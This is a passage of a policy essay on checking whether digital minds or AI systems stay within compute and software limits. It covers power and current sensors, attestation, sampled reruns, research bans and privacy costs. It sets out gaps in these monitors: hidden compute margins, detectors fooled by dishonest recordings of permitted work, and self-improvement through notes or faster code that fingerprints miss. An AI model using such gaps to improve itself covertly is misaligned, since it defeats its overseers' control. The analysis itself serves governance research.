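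An electricity meter on a known machine might show how much computing the machine does. The power it draws is:

P = r × F + P₀

F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the power used for everything else, such as cooling. If r and P₀ were constant, an inspector could calculate F from the meter reading. But r depends on the number format and even on the numbers being multiplied, so the same reading is consistent with many values of F.

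Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these variations on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because they measured capacity in the declared number format, and chips perform more operations per second in shorter formats. Extra checks, such as rerunning the declared work, reduced the figure to about 6 per cent at best.

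For a mind with a quota of 10^15 FLOP/s, a 6 per cent margin of error comes to about 1.9 × 10^21 operations a year. That is several times what a mind trained with 10^24 operations would need to train on its own coding puzzles, so even the best meter would be too imprecise to confirm that no such training had taken place.

Even a perfect compute meter would miss most efficiency gains, because they don't increase the number of operations. Faster code is a partial exception when the cap is on chips, because it keeps them busier, and busier chips usually draw more power.

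### Telling training from ordinary running

The current a chip draws fluctuates differently when it trains a model than when it runs one. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work, in which the chip ran a finished model or sat idle. The detector flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training.

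The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Earlier detectors, which had learned from labelled examples of training, were 97 or 98 per cent accurate in ordinary conditions but did much worse against some disguises that were not in those examples.

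These are impressive results from one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, but they depend on the permitted work being recorded honestly. Inspectors will notice if the recordings leave out something permitted, because the alarm will sound almost constantly. If the recordings include training, however, the detector can miss training without giving any sign of failure.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is nearly three a day. At that rate, a million monitored minds would set off about 2.7 million false alarms every day, though a single alarm is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

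Learning causes a more basic problem. Training stands out in today's AI systems because they mostly run with fixed weights. A digital person would presumably learn all the time, which for an AI system might mean adjusting its weights. The recordings of permitted work would then have to include this learning, and a detector that allows it may also allow forbidden training.

Other signals exist only when a system uses many chips. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could restrict a cluster to inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers measuring traffic inside a single server. It rates this as moderately feasible but says it may not help much, because training and inference both spread work across the server's chips. A mind running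 on one chip produces no traffic between chips to measure.

Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification useful but too coarse to determine whether a developer has followed the rules. It can show that a chip is training something, but not what the training achieves. It also misses improvements that need no training, such as better notes or faster code.

When inspectors can't be sure that a machine is following the rules, the MIRI draft requires its owner to switch it off. A company would lose business, but a digital person on that machine would stop running. A regulator of digital persons would need a milder response to uncertainty, such as moving the mind to a machine that inspectors trust.

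### Attesting the software

Attestation gives inspectors evidence about the program itself. It works in four steps:

1. The chip starts up only with system software that the regulator has approved.
2. That software calculates a fingerprint of the mind's program and weights. The fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string of digits that changes completely if even one bit of the original changes.
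3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its owner cannot read.
4. The regulator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones.

A mind could prove to a regulator that it was still running last year's approved version without revealing its weights or anything it had thought or remembered.

Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious form, in which chips also certify where a model came from. A certificate might state that certain code and data had turned one set of weights into another. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes and implements a limited version, which runs safety tests in a protected part of the machine so that auditors know which model produced the results. A regulator could similarly tie a mind's score on an ability test to the fingerprint of the version that took it.

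Nvidia's H100 already has hardware for this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the hardware's main limitation is that current versions do not support work spread over several chips. That is a serious obstacle to inspecting companies, whose training runs use thousands of chips, but not to inspecting a mind that fits on one chip.

The technology is not yet in general use. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the four AI vendors it examined lets customers use Nvidia's protection through their ordinary interfaces. A customer therefore can't use it to confirm which model wrote an answer.

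Attestation also depends on the chip's own security, which has a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after making a chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Even a secure chip can verify only what the fingerprint covers. If the fingerprint covers the weights but not the mind's notes and tools, the mind can improve those without changing it. If it covers the notes too, the fingerprint changes every time the mind writes something down.

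### Rerunning a sample of the work

Inspectors could also check a log by repeating part of the work it records. The developer keeps a record of the code, data and intermediate results. Inspectors pick segments at random, rerun them on computers they trust, and check whether the results approximately match. Baker and colleagues trace this idea to several earlier papers, including Shavit's 2023 proposal for monitoring large training runs.

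If a fraction f of the segments is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose a mind divides a year's log into 8,760 one-hour segments and 1 per cent of them are false. Inspectors who check 300 segments have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. If only 0.1 per cent are false, they have to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

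Rerunning 300 hours of computation takes twelve and a half days on a similar chip. To do this once for each of a million minds, inspectors would need about 34,000 chips running all year.

A mind might need only an hour to install an improvement, and a random check would probably miss that hour. But the new software would keep running afterwards. If the log still listed the old software, reruns of later segments might give different answers.

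Inspectors could still miss faster code because it is designed to give the same answers. They would also have to compare the time and number of operations. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar test for data centres, in which declared work that seems unnecessarily slow may mean the machine is also doing something else.

Rerunning also requires a record of everything that went into the machine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint and timestamp for all traffic in and out of a data centre. The operator keeps the data and must later show that the declared work matches the fingerprints. Inspectors would have to examine the conversations they sampled, but would not need to store everyone's. The proposal is meant only to establish what the machine did, so others would have to decide whether that was allowed.

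Rerunning an hour of a digital person's life, unlike rerunning an AI company's calculations, might create a second copy of the person that lives through that hour and then stops. If digital minds have experiences, inspectors who reran 300 hours of each mind's life would create and end a great many such copies. They could avoid this by rerunning only tasks that needed very little of the mind, but they would then learn less.

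### A changed mind is not always a better one

All these software checks are much better at detecting change than at detecting improvement. Changing one of a mind's 40 billion weights produces a completely different fingerprint, whether the change makes the mind cleverer, makes it worse or has no noticeable effect. Nobody has an equivalent fingerprint for ability, although *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that regulators need "capability attestation" as well as proof that an AI agent runs on verified hardware.

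Freezing the weights would keep the fingerprint constant, but the mind could then learn only by taking notes. Freezing would be worse for an emulated brain, which might be unable to form lasting new memories, because brains store long-term memories largely by changing the connections between neurons.

A regulator could approve the way a mind learns instead of its exact weights. Each day, the chip would certify that it had produced the new weights from the old ones using approved learning code and the day's experiences. This would catch a mind that rewrote its learning code or copied weights from elsewhere, but not one that improved greatly through ordinary learning, as the runner did when he taught himself to remember 79 digits.

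No program can read a mind's software and correctly tell a regulator how able the mind is in every case. This follows from Rice's theorem, proved in the early 1950s, which covers properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No program can perfectly check whether other programs play chess well, because such a checker could also be used to determine whether any program P eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every P. To test P, one would write a program Q that runs P, ignores the result, and then plays excellent chess. Q plays well if P stops and never makes a move if P runs forever, so checking Q would reveal whether P stops.

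The theorem is narrower than it may sound:

- It does not prevent anyone from reading off the number of weights, comparing two files or finding a forbidden piece of code. These are facts about how the program is written.
- It rules out a method that works for all programs, but a method may still work for one particular program or a restricted family of them.
- It assumes that a program may run forever. An inspector can find out whether a mind solves a given problem within 10^18 operations by running it for 10^18 operations.

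The last point is why ability tests are possible. They can't be exhaustive, because there are 2^1,000 possible questions that are just 1,000 bits long. This is a practical difficulty that would remain even if Rice's theorem were false.

The theorem doesn't cover efficiency, since two programs that give the same answers at different speeds count as doing the same thing. Similar arguments show that many general questions about running time are also undecidable, but an inspector can still measure how long a particular program takes on a particular task.

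A regulator could also let a mind change its code only with a mathematical proof that the new code gives the same answers as the old. Such a proof can be extremely hard to find, but a simple program can check it. The regulator would then know that the mind had not learned to answer new questions, and would only have to measure how much faster it had become.

The MIRI draft offers a less mathematical way to do the same thing. Inspectors of medium-sized training runs could require developers to use methods from an approved list, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research. Such a list is easier to enforce than a ban on "improvement", but it would stop harmless changes that nobody had yet approved.

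### Restricting the research

Checks on research aim to prevent the development of better methods, or to detect them before minds install them. Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on ways to train large models outside monitored facilities. Officials would classify each restricted topic as banned or as controlled, which means that governments monitor the work. Countries could not fund, publish, teach or host banned research. Narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

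Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but necessary here. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try. They also want the option of restricting other approaches to AI, including connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain. Brain emulation would probably need such a map, so a ban on connectomics could delay it too.

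Article IX covers enforcement. Each country would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers working near the restricted topics, penalises violations and gives people a secure way to report accidental discoveries. International officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from banned research.

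Article X adds protection for whistleblowers, including asylum for them and their families, and cancels any contract that would keep them silent. It also allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, which would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

Scher and colleagues think this is feasible partly because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a different kind of AI, which would be much harder to detect than a large project.

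Interviews and whistleblowers work best when a violation involves many people. Baker and colleagues expect these checks to weaken as AI takes over more of the research. They suggest that developers could train AI engineers to report violations, though a human could remove that training. A single mind that improves itself may have no colleagues to report it, and the only evidence might be in its private notes or thoughts.

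It would also be hard to say which of those thoughts count as research. A mind that finds a faster way to do mental arithmetic has improved its own algorithm, but so has a child who learns to carry digits in addition. A ban would need to permit ordinary study while forbidding changes to the underlying software, but if a mind learns by changing its weights, studying might also change its software.

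### Publishing discoveries instead

The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about AI, favours much more openness in *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026). In the scenario it recommends, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that companies could still research new algorithms but would have to publish them. An international consortium would then decide which ones were too dangerous to use.

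Publishing new enhancement methods would help a regulator set quotas for digital minds. The regulator could test each method, estimate how much it helped at a given quota, and look for it in the software that minds were running. Every mind could also read about the same discoveries, so none would get far ahead by keeping one to itself. But publication would also let anyone try to install a banned method without having to rediscover it.

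A critic in the online discussion of Plan A fears that researchers will probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to give an AI superhuman ability on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centres would then be of little use. The critic wants to treat advanced AI knowledge somewhat like nuclear secrets, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading it. In the critic's view, much of the benefit would come from slowing research, since AI has advanced largely because researchers shared their discoveries. The critic's main example is Google's publication of the Transformer, on which OpenAI and Anthropic later built.

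A defender of the plan replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to assess the risks of AI and the companies' claims about safety. Restricting speech also has its usual drawbacks. The defender was open to stricter rules if there were enough political support and a way to reduce the harm.

Another participant asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials oversaw each other's laboratories, as the critic proposed, and one of the laboratories discovered an extremely efficient algorithm. Both governments would know about it, and either could use it in secret. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad news, and valued secrecy mainly for the delay it would bring. This is a strong objection to relying on secrecy permanently. If the algorithm ran on modest hardware, chip inspections would be unlikely to find it, so each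 government would have to trust the other not to use it.

The critic's fear is more urgent if someone could find such an algorithm without large machines. One reader thought this unlikely because about 90 per cent of past progress had depended on scale. But that figure describes improvements to language models, so it is weak evidence about the new kind of AI the critic has in mind. Even for language models, Barnett found that about half of the innovations he studied would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s.

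### Pausing software while hardware grows

Forethought's objection to Plan A concerns hardware. In the scenario, software progress pauses around 2030 but the world keeps building chips. Total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make a software intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement broke down, the explosion would therefore be faster by a factor of:

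5 × 5 = 25 in 2033

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 in 2040

An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. The published but banned algorithms add to that tinder, because anyone who broke the agreement could install them almost immediately.

Plan A's safeguard is to place each country's data centres where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would detect a violation and act in time, given the enormous economic damage from destroying the data centres, especially if the government would lose its own too.

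Forethought leans towards the reverse policy of stopping hardware production and letting software improve slowly, though it isn't sure which policy is safer. That would leave less spare compute to speed up an explosion, and governments could add chips later more easily than they could destroy existing ones. But software is easier to steal than hardware, and more efficient models may reason in ways people can't read, whereas larger models could keep writing their reasoning out in words.

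A digital mind poses the same danger on a small scale. If regulators froze its software but let its quota grow, the mind might later install several years of banned improvements at once, on a much larger machine. If they instead fixed the quota and approved software changes gradually, each step would be smaller and they would have time to test it.

### When a research ban adds to a cap

Forethought also draws two conclusions from the finding that many algorithmic gains grow with the size of the training run. The first is that a research ban is less necessary under a strict cap on training. Scher and colleagues base part of their case for a ban on the threefold yearly gain, but some of that gain came from the growth of training runs, which a cap would stop. At the slower rate that Patel and Han measured in small training runs, five years of research would give about a 9.5-fold gain instead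 of 243-fold.

The second conclusion is that a research ban is less effective if training runs keep growing, because scale-dependent improvements become more valuable and harder to overlook. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. With today's compute, even a badly built one might be 100 times more efficient than the older design, so someone would soon notice. It might therefore be hard to hold back algorithmic progress under Plan A, in which, by Forethought's account, training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 operations by 2035.

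The second conclusion seems stronger, because a large advantage is hard to miss. The first, which relies on past averages, weakens the argument that steady progress will soon make a cap useless. But Scher and colleagues also fear sudden jumps and new kinds of AI that need little compute, and Forethought admits that past progress may be a poor guide to these.

A 9.5-fold gain would still matter for quotas meant to keep digital persons roughly equal if only some minds had it. A research ban might slow the gain for everyone, but it would do little to close the gap between minds that had already installed a better method and those that hadn't. Publishing the method and helping every mind install it might do more.

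### The cost in privacy

Baker and colleagues propose ways to inspect software without exposing it. Both sides could agree on a program that examines the weights and logs inside a sealed computer and releases only a short result, such as pass or fail. This would protect a digital person's memories as well as a company's secrets. But a result of "fail" alone would give the person no way to challenge a mistake, and a fuller explanation would reveal more of what the program found.

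The treaty proposals deal mainly with company and state secrets, so the last column of the table is this report's judgement about what each check would mean for a digital person.

| Check | Evidence it needs | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Serial numbers, locations and notice of transfers | Low: shows what machine the mind runs on and where |
| Cloud audits | Allocation logs, bills and usage figures | Moderate: shows how much the mind thinks, and when |
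| Power and current sensors | Continuous readings and trustworthy recordings of permitted work | Moderate: shows when the mind is active and perhaps when it is learning |
| Attestation | A secure chip and a list of approved fingerprints | Low if only the fingerprint leaves the machine, though it reveals every change |
| Rerunning logged work | The mind's weights, everything it received and produced, and trusted chips | Very high: exposes private thoughts and conversations unless inspectors use a sealed computer, and may create copies of the mind |
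| Interviews and embedded auditors | Access to researchers, their workplaces and employment records | High: puts people and minds under lasting observation because of what they know |
| Whistleblower programmes | Colleagues who know of a violation and a safe way to report it | Moderate: encourages colleagues to report on each other |
| Compulsory publication | Full descriptions of new methods | Low for personal life, but a mind could not keep its discoveries to itself |
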